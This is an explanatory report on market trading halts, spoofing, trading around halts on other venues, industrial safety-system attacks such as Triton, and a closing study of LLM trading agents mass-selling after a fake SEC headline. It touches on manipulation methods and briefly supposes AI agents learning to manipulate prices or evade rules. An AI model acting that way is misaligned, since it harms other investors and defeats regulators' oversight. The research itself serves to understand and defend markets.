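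The court had ordered Sarao to hand over $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount. A trader who cares only about money and expects the same treatment if caught can expect to profit from spoofing as long as he thinks the chance of being caught is below one in three. Leniency towards an informant may therefore be worthwhile, since it reduces one person's punishment but raises the chance of catching everybody else. But traders can also adapt to detection rules. One who knew the six criteria of the Canadian study could leave his false order in place for two seconds, or place it from a different account. Brogaard and colleagues think that regulators keep the definition of spoofing vague to discourage people from trading just outside it.

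Enforcement has become much heavier since the years these studies cover. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 over spoofing in metals and US Treasury futures, but false orders have remained a problem. After a case involving TD Securities, Ladley, Oriol and Veryzhenko wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in December 2024 about tackling spoofing through market design rather than enforcement. The figures on quote stuffing are even older, ending in 2016, and the channel test describes Nasdaq in 2010. Trading programs that learn to manipulate without instructions would make intent even harder to prove.

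A safeguard can resist false orders by ignoring signals that traders can fake for little money. LULD's 15-second wait already does this to some extent. In the earlier example of a $25 stock whose band ends at $23.75, a spoofer can't just leave a false offer at $23.75, because it would immediately sell to everyone bidding more than that. He would first have to sell real shares to all those buyers, then keep his offer in place for 15 seconds while anyone could take it. But if the price has already fallen to $23.80, few of those buyers are left. If someone then takes 1,000 of his shares at $23.75, he loses only about $50, so the protection is weakest when the stock is already close to a pause.

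## Trading on another venue when one is halted

Investors who wanted to sell before a halt usually still want to sell during it, and some look for another venue where they can trade the same share or a close substitute. If they find one, the selling continues there, often with fewer buyers.

### Subrahmanyam's two markets

Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper, which explained why people sell early before a halt, also models two markets. The "dominant" market is more liquid, meaning it is easier to trade there without moving the price, and the "satellite" market is smaller. A circuit breaker stops trading in both. Even so, traders switch from the dominant market to the satellite, and price variability and liquidity both fall in the dominant market and rise in the satellite. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, his 2012 review for the British government, Subrahmanyam wrote that investors have a reason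 to switch if price moves in only one market can trigger the breaker, because they can take their orders to a substitute.

Suppose a fund has to sell 90 lots of a share (the figures are invented). Each lot lowers the price by 1 cent in the main market and by 2 cents in the smaller one. The cheapest split is 60 lots in the main market and 30 in the other, which lowers both prices by 60 cents. But if a fall of 50 cents in the main market would halt trading in both, the fund may sell 49 lots there and 41 in the smaller market. The main price then falls by 49 cents and the other by 82. A regulator watching only the main market would think the circuit breaker had steadied prices.

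Trading on another venue works only while the two venues' prices can differ. Traders who buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, as some did in the flash crash, still push the main venue's price towards the threshold. The faster they act, the less the fund gains by trading elsewhere.

Something similar happened in October 1989, when stock index futures in Chicago hit their price limits. The futures exchanges and the NYSE had not coordinated their limits, and according to Subrahmanyam's review, trading on the NYSE increased substantially as a result. Moser (1990) studied the episode and explained how a halt in one market can hurt people in another. An investor who owns shares may sell futures as a hedge, so that a gain on the futures covers a loss on the shares. If futures trading stops, the investor may be unable to collect the gain when the loss has to be paid.

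### Trading through NYSE halts

The NYSE could delay a share's opening when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance, but other venues could still trade it in the meantime. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011), in *When a halt is not a halt*, studied a sample of these delayed openings to see who gained and who lost from the trading elsewhere. Some of this trading took place on electronic communication networks, which match orders by computer outside the traditional exchanges.

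Trades made during the halts helped establish what the shares were worth, and trading conditions were better once the NYSE reopened. Orders waiting on the electronic networks contained useful information even before the halts. During the halts, buy and sell orders there became more balanced and gathered around the price at which the NYSE would reopen.

The people who traded during the halts faced extremely high trading costs and price volatility. In effect, they bore the cost of finding a price that everybody who had waited could then use. The halts may not have caused all of the extra cost, because the NYSE delayed an opening only when orders were lopsided, which is a bad time to trade on any venue.

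Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the problems of coordinating halts across markets were not well understood, and noted that regulations often let traders get around a halt by using another venue. Their results give reasons both for and against closing that route, since doing so would protect some people from expensive trades but leave the NYSE with less information when it reopened.

Secondary venues contribute much less to finding a price when every venue has to stop. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* found that during such halts most price discovery happens on the exchange where a share has its main listing. IEX, which runs a competing exchange, left open whether the other venues' small contribution was helpful, neutral or harmful.

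### The NYSE outage of 8 July 2015

A technical fault stopped all trading on the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. on 8 July 2015, more than half of the trading day. The other exchanges stayed open, and the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) shows that trading moved to them, with Nasdaq taking a large share. Investors traded $87.3 billion of shares in NYSE-listed companies that day, within the year's normal range of $65 billion to $126 billion.

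Trading became more expensive, though. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average gap between the best prices to buy and sell NYSE-listed shares widened by 47%, from 0.183% to 0.269%. Someone who bought and immediately sold $10,000 of shares would have lost about $27 instead of $18. The value of the orders waiting at the best prices fell by 20%. Nasdaq-listed shares hardly changed on either measure, so the outage probably caused both changes.

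The gap increased most, by 51%, for the smallest companies' shares. For the least-traded 30% of NYSE-listed shares, the NYSE alone had offered the best price for 10% to 25% of the day. Other exchanges replaced the missing orders in small companies' shares, but at worse prices. An alternative venue is therefore a better buffer for large companies' shares, which already trade actively on several exchanges, than for small companies' shares.

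This protection did not depend on the fault being accidental. An attacker who disabled the NYSE would have made trading more expensive, but to stop trading they would have had to disable the other exchanges too.

### The pauses of 24 August 2015

Before the market opened on 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fund SPY was down by more than 5%, according to *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff. E-Mini futures had reached their 5% limit, so anyone who wanted to sell below that limit had to trade something else.

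Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pauses then followed one after another. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites the SEC note's count of 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), and 220 were in other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, the NYSE's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that the ETFs held. Suppose an ETF's holdings were worth $100 at their last known prices, and the ETF had fallen to $90. A trading firm could buy it for $90 and sell half the holdings for $50, but it would have to guess the value of the half that had not opened. If those shares then opened 20%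 lower, they would bring in only $40 and the firm would make nothing. Many firms would reasonably wait, and with fewer buyers the ETF would fall further.

Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, put much of the blame on this break between the ETFs and their holdings. They also reported that 773 of the halts came when prices reached the upper band and 505 when they reached the lower one, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a recovery. They worked for BlackRock, which sells ETFs and had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the exchanges. The extreme volatility of the QQQ fund is evidence that missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because the fund holds Nasdaq-listed shares and all of those opened on time.

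In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for what the paused funds had in common. Among the 926 ETFs in their sample, those with the largest jumps in trading were 7 times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and those that lost the most waiting orders were 5 times as likely as those that lost the fewest. Funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, possibly because investors sell such funds to get out of the whole market quickly. Of the 231 funds in the sample that paused, 180 first did so in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their usual width.

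Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* adds that many investors had placed market orders, which accept whatever price is available, and that these orders helped push prices down. So a rush to sell, a lack of buyers and missing share prices all contributed to the fall, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

Traders could not avoid a pause by trading the same ETF on another exchange, because LULD pauses apply everywhere in the United States. But the rule paused each security separately, so sometimes an ETF stopped trading while the shares it owned continued, or some of those shares stopped while the ETF continued. Late openings can also delay the market-wide circuit breaker. IEX found that on 9 March 2020 some S&P 500 shares had not yet traded when the market opened, so the official index took several minutes to reflect how far the market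 had fallen. The breaker did not halt trading until 9:34.

### Moving electricity out of California on paper

During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, traders deliberately used another venue to avoid a safeguard, the state grid operator's cap on the price of power bought at short notice. In the "False Export" strategy, described by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2016), a seller bought electricity inside California and scheduled it in advance for export. The electricity never left the state, but the seller then scheduled it to come back at short notice, disguised as power from outside California, which let the seller evade the cap.

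This was regulatory arbitrage, meaning that the sellers moved an activity into a form to which the rule did not apply. They needed only a second set of paperwork, not a real venue across the border. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found significant manipulation in their 2003 report, but FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* named supply shortages and a badly flawed market design as the root causes of the crisis. According to the summary in FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements*, the manipulation prolonged the crisis and worsened its economic harm.

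FERC responded to the crisis by capping prices across the West, so sellers could no longer escape a cap by selling across a state border. It has since withdrawn the West-wide cap, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Eliminates Western ‘Soft’ Price Cap* (2026), on the grounds that new markets and wider powers have improved monitoring.

### Which American halts apply everywhere

A rule filing by the exchange Cboe EDGA in the Federal Register (2026) describes two kinds of trading halt on US stock exchanges, one for trouble in a security and one for trouble at an exchange. The exchange where a security has its main listing declares a "regulatory halt", and every other US venue must then stop trading that security until the main exchange allows it to resume. An "operational halt" applies only on the exchange that declares it, as in the July 2015 outage.

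| Halt | Reason | Where trading stops |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Large fall in the S&P 500 | All US shares and the options on them |
| LULD pause | One security's price stays at the edge of its band | That security, on all US venues |
| News halt | Important company news is out or on its way | That security, on all US venues |
| Data halt | The public price feed fails or runs seriously late | The affected securities, on all US venues |
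| Operational halt | A problem at one exchange | That exchange only |

The data halt exists because a single processor combines the quotes and trades from all venues into one public feed for each group of securities. If that processor fails, the main exchange can stop trading on every venue, even if all the exchanges are working. Quote stuffers could in principle trigger such a halt by slowing the feed, but the delay would have to be material and unlikely to end soon, and the main exchange would decide after consulting the processor. The delays of a few milliseconds that bursts of orders have caused are far too short to meet that standard.

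### Overnight trading

Until recently, hardly anyone could trade US shares overnight, so a halt at the end of the day left investors with few other places to trade. Several alternative trading systems (private venues outside the exchanges) now offer overnight trading. It made up only 0.9% of US share trading in August 2026, but its average daily volume was about 4.6 times its level a year earlier, according to SEC staff figures reported in UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*. NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe, 24X and MEMX all planned to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*).

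The SEC approved temporary protections for these hours in August. Under its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), one price band applies to all US venues between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The band is based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and runs from 20% below the lower to 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and bad news takes it to $45 by the evening, the overnight band runs from $36 to $60, so the share can fall 28% from its close without leaving the band. By comparison, the daytime band for the largest companies is 5% and moves with the price.

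Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of the overnight band, but the main listing exchange can call a regulatory halt if it thinks one is needed, for example because traders keep placing orders outside the band. The halt then applies on all US venues for the rest of the night. This discretion makes the halt harder to predict, but a trader who wants one knows that cheap orders outside the band might help to persuade the exchange.

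Other halts will be routine. According to NYSE's *Extended-Hours Trading* (2026), the main exchanges have agreed to keep a share out of overnight trading before a stock split, merger or one of several other changes takes effect, even if the share's own listing exchange is closed at night. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) confirms that all participating exchanges have adopted the same list of changes, so no exchange can attract business by trading a share that the others have halted.

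### Tokens, derivatives and foreign exchanges

A tokenised share is a digital token that represents a share or follows its price. Blue Ocean (2025), which runs an overnight trading system, announced that it intended to trade tokenised versions of US-listed shares. NYSE is developing a separate platform for trading tokenised shares and funds around the clock, but it still needs the SEC's approval.

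Whether a token stops trading when its share does will probably depend on its legal status. The US rules cover all trading centres in listed shares, so a token that counts as the share itself should stop with it on any regulated US venue, but a token issued abroad to track the share's price may not be covered. Round-the-clock trading also leaves some hours uncovered, because the new overnight bands apply only from Sunday to Thursday. A platform that is open on Saturdays will need its own price limits and somebody with the authority to call a halt.

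Trading halts only partly cover derivatives. The market-wide breaker also stops options, as IFLR's *PRIMER* explains, but a pause in one share does not stop an index future or an ETF that includes it. Futures exchanges also have their own limits. During the flash crash of 2010, the five-second pause in futures trading in Chicago did not stop share trading in New York, and on 24 August 2015 stock index futures reached their limit while the ETF SPY was still trading.

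American trading halts do not bind foreign exchanges, although an exchange may choose to follow them. In July 2026 the London Stock Exchange announced LSE 24, a new venue planned to trade on weekdays from 6 p.m. to 8:50 a.m. Central European Time. In 2012 Subrahmanyam expected that if a multinational company's shares stopped trading in the Netherlands, trading would move outside the European Union or into "dark pools", private venues where large investors trade directly with one another. He also thought that programmers could design algorithms to avoid triggering a circuit breaker, and that these algorithms might move trading beyond the reach of regulators.

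### Stopping everywhere or leaving alternatives open

A coordinated halt stops traders from continuing a sell-off on another exchange, but it also closes the other exchanges that kept the market working in July 2015. If the NYSE's technical fault had stopped trading everywhere, nobody could have traded its listed shares for 3 hours and 38 minutes. American rules sensibly apply regulatory halts to every exchange, because a disorderly price is likely to be disorderly wherever the share trades. An operational halt applies only to the exchange with the fault, since a broken computer there is no reason to stop trading elsewhere.

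The distinction works less well when the shared parts fail. Every regulatory halt depends on the main listing exchange, and every venue relies on the public data feed. Exchanges may not normally trade overnight unless that feed is running. Because delays in preparing the feed for overnight use had held up 24X, a new exchange, for so long, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief to 24X National Exchange LLC* (2026) lets it trade overnight without the feed from 24 January 2027 if the feed is still not ready. That would reduce dependence on one processor but make it harder for investors to compare prices across venues.

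Brokers can also create a single point of failure by all relying on one venue. In August 2024, during a few turbulent days in world markets, Blue Ocean's system was disrupted and it cancelled trades. Markets Media's *Blue Ocean ATS Resumes After Cancelling Trades* reports that the broker Robinhood, which sent its customers' overnight orders there, had to suspend overnight trading. Having more exchanges open at night should make such a failure less serious.

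Coordinating halts across venues both helps and hinders somebody who wants to cause a halt. It makes a false trigger more powerful, because one well-placed set of orders can stop trading in a share on every US venue at once. But it also leaves that person fewer places to profit while others can't trade. They can still trade close substitutes, such as index futures, similar companies' shares and foreign listings. A halt that covers more of these is harder to exploit, though it also stops more people who had nothing to do with the problem from trading.

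Subrahmanyam doubted that halts do much good. If regulators insist on having them, he argued, they should apply the same halt across markets but require large percentage moves on more than one exchange to trigger it. Then a freak trade on one exchange could not halt trading on all the others, and a manipulator would have to move prices on several exchanges instead of one. The drawback is that when a crash starts in one market, the halt would not begin until the fall had spread to others.

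Long halts give people more reason both to sell early and to trade on other venues. If an exchange halts a share at 10 p.m. under the new overnight rules, shareholders can't sell it on any US venue for at least six hours, so an exchange in London or a token issued abroad may become much more attractive.

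## Standing limits and attacks on industrial safety systems

Most of the market safeguards described so far take effect only after a signal that traders can anticipate or fake, but a limit on how much chlorine a factory may store applies all the time. Chlorine is a poisonous gas that industry ships and stores in large tanks, and a smaller tank releases less of it whether a hurricane, a faulty valve or a bomb breaks it open. Perrow relied heavily on standing limits like this one in his later work, which also covers deliberate harm.

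### Perrow's case for smaller targets

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that the United States should shrink its most dangerous targets as well as protect them. According to a 2008 review in American Scientist, he blamed the country's vulnerability on concentrations of energy (as in dams and toxic or explosive substances), of people, and of economic and political power.

Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, describes Perrow's example of 90-ton rail tank cars that carry chlorine through American cities every day. Perrow thought a release could endanger up to seven million people and wanted smaller loads and routes that avoided large cities. The government's rail security plan of May 2007 proposed secure storage areas, faster journeys and fewer unattended tank cars. Those measures make a tank car harder to attack, but if one derails in a city, the full 90 tons can still escape.

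A smaller load of hazardous material limits the damage from an attack in advance, as a cap on a trader's position limits losses in a market. It does so without a device to recognise the attack or a theory of who might attack or why. Perrow ranked natural disasters as the greatest danger, followed by industrial accidents and then terrorism, so he could justify smaller targets without forecasting any attacks. *Risky business*, in Issues in Science and Technology, agrees that most measures against natural and industrial disasters would also reduce the harm from terrorism, except in the case of a terrorist's nuclear weapon, where the attacker brings the dangerous material with him.

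Storing less chlorine protects better than spreading the same amount over more sites. Suppose a company keeps 90 tons in one tank, which has a 1% chance each year of bursting and releasing everything. The average release is 0.9 tons a year. If the company moves the chlorine to nine distant tanks of 10 tons, each with the same 1% chance, the average is still 0.9 tons. The largest single release falls from 90 tons to 10, which is valuable if a large cloud would reach a town and a small one wouldn't. Storing only 30 tons in total would also reduce the average, to 0.3 tons a year.

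Spreading the tanks out also gives the company more sites to guard. Say an attacker has a 10% chance of success against the one large 90-ton tank, for an expected release of 9 tons. With the same guards divided among nine sites, the chance might rise to 50%, but a successful attack would release only 10 tons, for an expected release of 5 tons. The advantage of spreading out disappears if the attacker can strike two sites at once, which raises the expected release to 10 tons. It also disappears if the nine tanks stand side by side and one explosion can burst them all.

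### The price of a standing limit

Smaller and more separate units often cost more to run. Companies built large plants to save money, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. But they also rank backup parts and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Removing a hazard usually works best and often costs least. Both can be true, since a company designing a new plant can choose a process that needs little chlorine, while the owner of an old plant may have to rebuild the plant to do the same.

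Perrow did not expect companies to make such changes unless the law forced them to, and he did not expect Congress to pass such a law while its members depended on industry for campaign money. He may have been too pessimistic, since Stockton reports that in the summer of 2007 both houses voted to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government did, despite the industry's initial opposition.

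The review in American Scientist raises a different objection, that lower concentrations only move the danger to other places, people or times. This is a serious problem for rerouting trains, because the chlorine then passes through another town. It also applies to small tanks, which need more frequent deliveries, so people along the road may face more spills, though smaller ones. The objection is much weaker when a factory replaces chlorine with something harmless.

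Companies can also get around a limit, as electricity sellers in California got around a price cap. A factory could obey a cap on its tanks while leaving full railcars on a siding outside the fence. A standing limit therefore still needs inspectors and a definition of storage that includes those railcars. Inspectors have an easier job than an exchange, though, because a tank stays the same size from day to day and they do not have to judge it in seconds.

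### The Triton intrusion

A device that must detect danger and then act can fail at either task, and an intruder can try to make it fail. Intruders tried this in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where they installed malicious software, later known as Triton, on the safety controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), these computers start a safe shutdown in an emergency. Fortune (2022) reported that the plant's work with sulfur could cause an explosion if not properly regulated.

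Switching off the controllers could have led to an explosion only if something else in the plant also went wrong. But an intruder might be able to cause that too while the controllers were off.

Engineers expect electronic parts to wear out, so they give a safety controller several processors that run the same program and compare their results. If one processor fails, the others can outvote it or shut the plant down. This works because a burnt-out chip in one processor does not damage the program in the rest. But if somebody changes an instruction in every copy of the program, the processors can all produce the same wrong answer, and adding more identical copies does not help. Perrow had a similar worry about the Internet and wanted to reduce the dominance of Microsoft Windows there.

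At the Saudi plant, comparing the copies did help. The FBI says bugs in the malicious software caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that investigators from the security company FireEye found that program code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check. FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the intruders accidentally shut down the plant while working towards the ability to damage it.

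The shutdown exposed the intruders because the designers had made the controllers stop the plant whenever they could not verify their own program. That was good design, but the plant was also lucky that the intruders made mistakes. A check that compares copies of the program will detect a difference between them but may miss an identical change to all of them. The plant also lost production during the shutdowns. Someone who wanted only to stop production could have done so by causing faults, just as someone who wants a trading halt can try to trigger one.

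The plant's staff did not recognise the first shutdown, in June, as an attack. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who supported the safety system could not diagnose the failures, and that the company called in security specialists only after the failures recurred. Dark Reading reports that the intruders returned several weeks after the first shutdown with an improved version of their software, made for that model of controller. It spread to other controllers within hours, before a safety feature triggered another shutdown.

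The FBI says the attackers later broke into one of the plant's file servers again to learn how the plant had responded. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into the computers of an American company with similar refineries. The department has charged a programmer at a Russian state research institute, but no court has tested the allegations.

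Jeffries and colleagues recommend that plants also have physical protection, such as dikes to contain spills, remote sites for dangerous processes, and pressure relief valves. Dikes and remote sites are standing limits. They reduce the harm if the safety controllers fail for any reason, and an intruder cannot move them by changing a program. A mechanical relief valve has to act, but it responds directly to pressure. It can still fail, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did when it stuck open. A plant still needs the controllers, because a dike cannot prevent an explosion.

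### Sagan on adding guards

Sites also commonly add guards instead of making the target smaller. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure.

Sagan used aircraft engines to explain the danger of adding backups. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy the other engines. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing on a flight, a plane with one engine would crash on 10% of its flights, a plane with two on about 8%, and a plane with three on nearly 12%. The 10% figure is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

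Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being one, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including an insider, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. It also describes the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. After death threats, officials posted extra security staff at her residence to prevent an attack from outside. Two of her bodyguards, one of them new to the unit, killed her.

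Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also contain an insider better. If five guards are fighting three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards makes little difference. A larger force can also make sure that nobody is alone with anything critical.

Rules that require two people can fail when an attacker coerces both. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, two managers had to work together to open the vault. Thieves kidnapped the families of both and left with £26 million. The bank could reasonably have assumed that the two managers would not both turn dishonest by chance, but the thieves gave them the same reason to help at the same time.

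Sagan's other main worry was that guards might rely on one another. Unlike a spare pump, a guard who knows that ten colleagues are also watching the fence may watch it less carefully. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that this was one reason more than 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft missed the upside-down switches that apparently made it crash.

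How much this matters depends on numbers nobody has measured. In the version Bunn examined, a single guard stops 75% of attacks, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If attackers have to get past every guard, two guards are the best number and stop 84% of attacks, while six stop none. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards are then the best number and stop about 92% of attacks, and adding more never makes the force useless. If the reduction is only 5%, a large force stops nearly every attack.

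Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a simulation to test Sagan's reasoning. Insiders could make security decline as the guard force grew. When guards relied on one another, much of the benefit of hiring more of them was lost and the insider problem got worse. Sagan had also argued that people who feel better protected take more risks, but in the simulation this did not reduce security by itself. The insider result assumes that the ability to supervise guards stays the same as their number grows, so a site that hires supervisors and vets its recruits as it expands might avoid the decline. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy in general.

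Bunn suggested staging mock attacks against guard forces of different sizes and measuring how well each force performs. Until someone runs those tests, Sagan's argument is a good reason to check that new guards are trustworthy and know their own duties, but it does not show that a site with too few guards should refuse to hire more.

### Preventing dangerous states whatever their cause

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) treat accidents and attacks as one problem. They argue that designers should worry less about who might attack and more about how the system could get into a state that an attacker could exploit. An analyst first lists the losses that nobody would accept, such as a cloud of chlorine over a town, then the plant states that could lead to them, and then the commands that could produce those states. A shutdown command, for example, is dangerous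 if it doesn't arrive when needed, arrives too late or stops too soon. The analyst looks for causes last, and lists sabotage alongside broken sensors and tired operators.

At Three Mile Island, a misleading valve light led people to run a dangerous plant that they believed to be safe. The US Department of Justice alleges that Triton's makers wanted the safety system at the Saudi plant to work unsafely while appearing normal, which would have the same effect. An independent instrument that measures the real state of the plant would help in both cases.

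Reliability is a poor guide in such cases. Leveson (2020) stresses that reliability is different from both safety and security. Processors that all run an altered program without a fault are still perfectly reliable. She also favors doing more than keeping intruders out. In an example from Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes harm. That distance would give them the same time to correct a false instruction from an impostor.

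The argument is strongest for protection that limits damage directly, such as distance between aircraft or a smaller stock of chlorine, and weaker for protection that depends on a signal. Installing a second instrument after an accident may permanently solve the problem of a broken light, but an intruder who learns about the second instrument may try to falsify it too. The Triton intruders adapted in a similar way, returning with better software after the first shutdown.

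Designers also need different tests for deliberate attacks. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it. Years of ordinary handling without a broken seal would not have exposed this weakness. Bunn recommends "red teams", people who pretend to be attackers, because a designer can easily overlook a strategy that an intelligent opponent will find.

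An opponent also makes it harder to share lessons from failures. Nuclear operators routinely exchange reports of safety incidents through international organisations, so a plant in one country can correct a fault that appeared in another. Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for nuclear security. Some secrecy makes sense, since the Triton intruders looked for information about the plant's response. But secrecy also makes the next plant more likely to mistake an attack for a technical fault, as the Saudi plant did in June 2017.

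## AI trading agents and market safeguards

AI trading agents are programs that decide on their own what to buy and sell. Some use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and others learn from their own profits and losses. Someone who wants hundreds of these agents to sell a company's shares may only have to publish a false headline, whereas the intruders at the Saudi plant had to break into its safety controllers.

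AI trading agents can harm a market in three ways. Many of them may react the same way to an event and sell at the same time, although none is trying to move the price. An outsider may exploit this by feeding them false news. Or an agent may learn, while pursuing profit, to manipulate prices or get around a rule. The agent itself is a strategic actor only in the third case, and a safeguard that works in the first two may not work there.

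### How three language models traded

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied herding and false news together. They first measured how three language models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw 108 market descriptions three times each, and had to answer each time with one order to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions gave recent prices and a position of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

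DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

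Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything after reading the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna nearly always held its shares after a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, usually saying the news needed confirmation.

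Gemini's answers to the tweet show that tests with old hoaxes can be misleading. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers identified the hack or called the news a hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous event without judging whether the claim was believable, and such recognition would not help it against a new hoax.

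### One headline and 400 agents

The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for a share worth $100. They ran each setting 50 times and used the same random price movements in the runs they compared. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, because TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes at least that long to make one. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

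That last figure gives a rough idea of how much selling the market can absorb. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price should settle about $2.50 below $100, where the other traders buy 200 a second. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%.

A group of 400 agents also owns 120,000 shares. The fake report of an SEC investigation reached about 93% of them, and if those agents all sell within four minutes, they sell about 470 shares a second. The same calculation gives a fall of nearly $6. The actual fall averaged about 9.6%, probably because the orders arrived unevenly and each one moved the price more once the market had become volatile.

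With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, whichever model they used. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a crash. With DeepSeek, crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 92% of runs with 200. The price recovered within minutes, but by then the agents had sold most of their owners' shares far too cheaply. Anyone who had sold the share short before publishing the headline could have bought it back at a profit without hacking any of the agents.

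The agents could also worsen a crash when nobody was trying to fool them. In a market without agents, a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3%, because the agents sold once it had dropped and they were losing money. Luna agents did not react to the price and did not deepen the fall.

Each sale looks reasonable on its own, just as each firm's decision to switch off its programs did in May 2010. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, but an order for 300 shares, worth about $30,000, is unlikely to exceed them.

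#### How far the result depends on the model

Replacing the fixed table of answers with live answers made little difference. When Luna decided for each of 200 agents, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same share as with the table.

The timing of decisions mattered much more. Real agents do not all work on a four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of the headline runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did.

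A market with more buyers can also withstand more agents. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and follow the same model. However, the simulation may understate the risk, because its other traders always know what the share is worth and keep buying whenever the price falls below that, whereas many buyers left the market in May 2010.

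### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena added a simplified version of Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) to the market. It never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price.

Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80, so the lower edge of a 5% band is $91.96. The share has lost 8% without reaching that edge. If the same fall had taken one minute, the share would have reached the edge after about 40 seconds. In the simulation, the band reduced the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 8.2%, but the price never stayed at the edge for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause.

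LULD had a larger effect in the crash that the agents did not start. Trading paused twice per run, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without LULD. The pauses prevented a little over half of the fall that the agents would otherwise have added. The agents' orders waited during each pause and went through afterwards.

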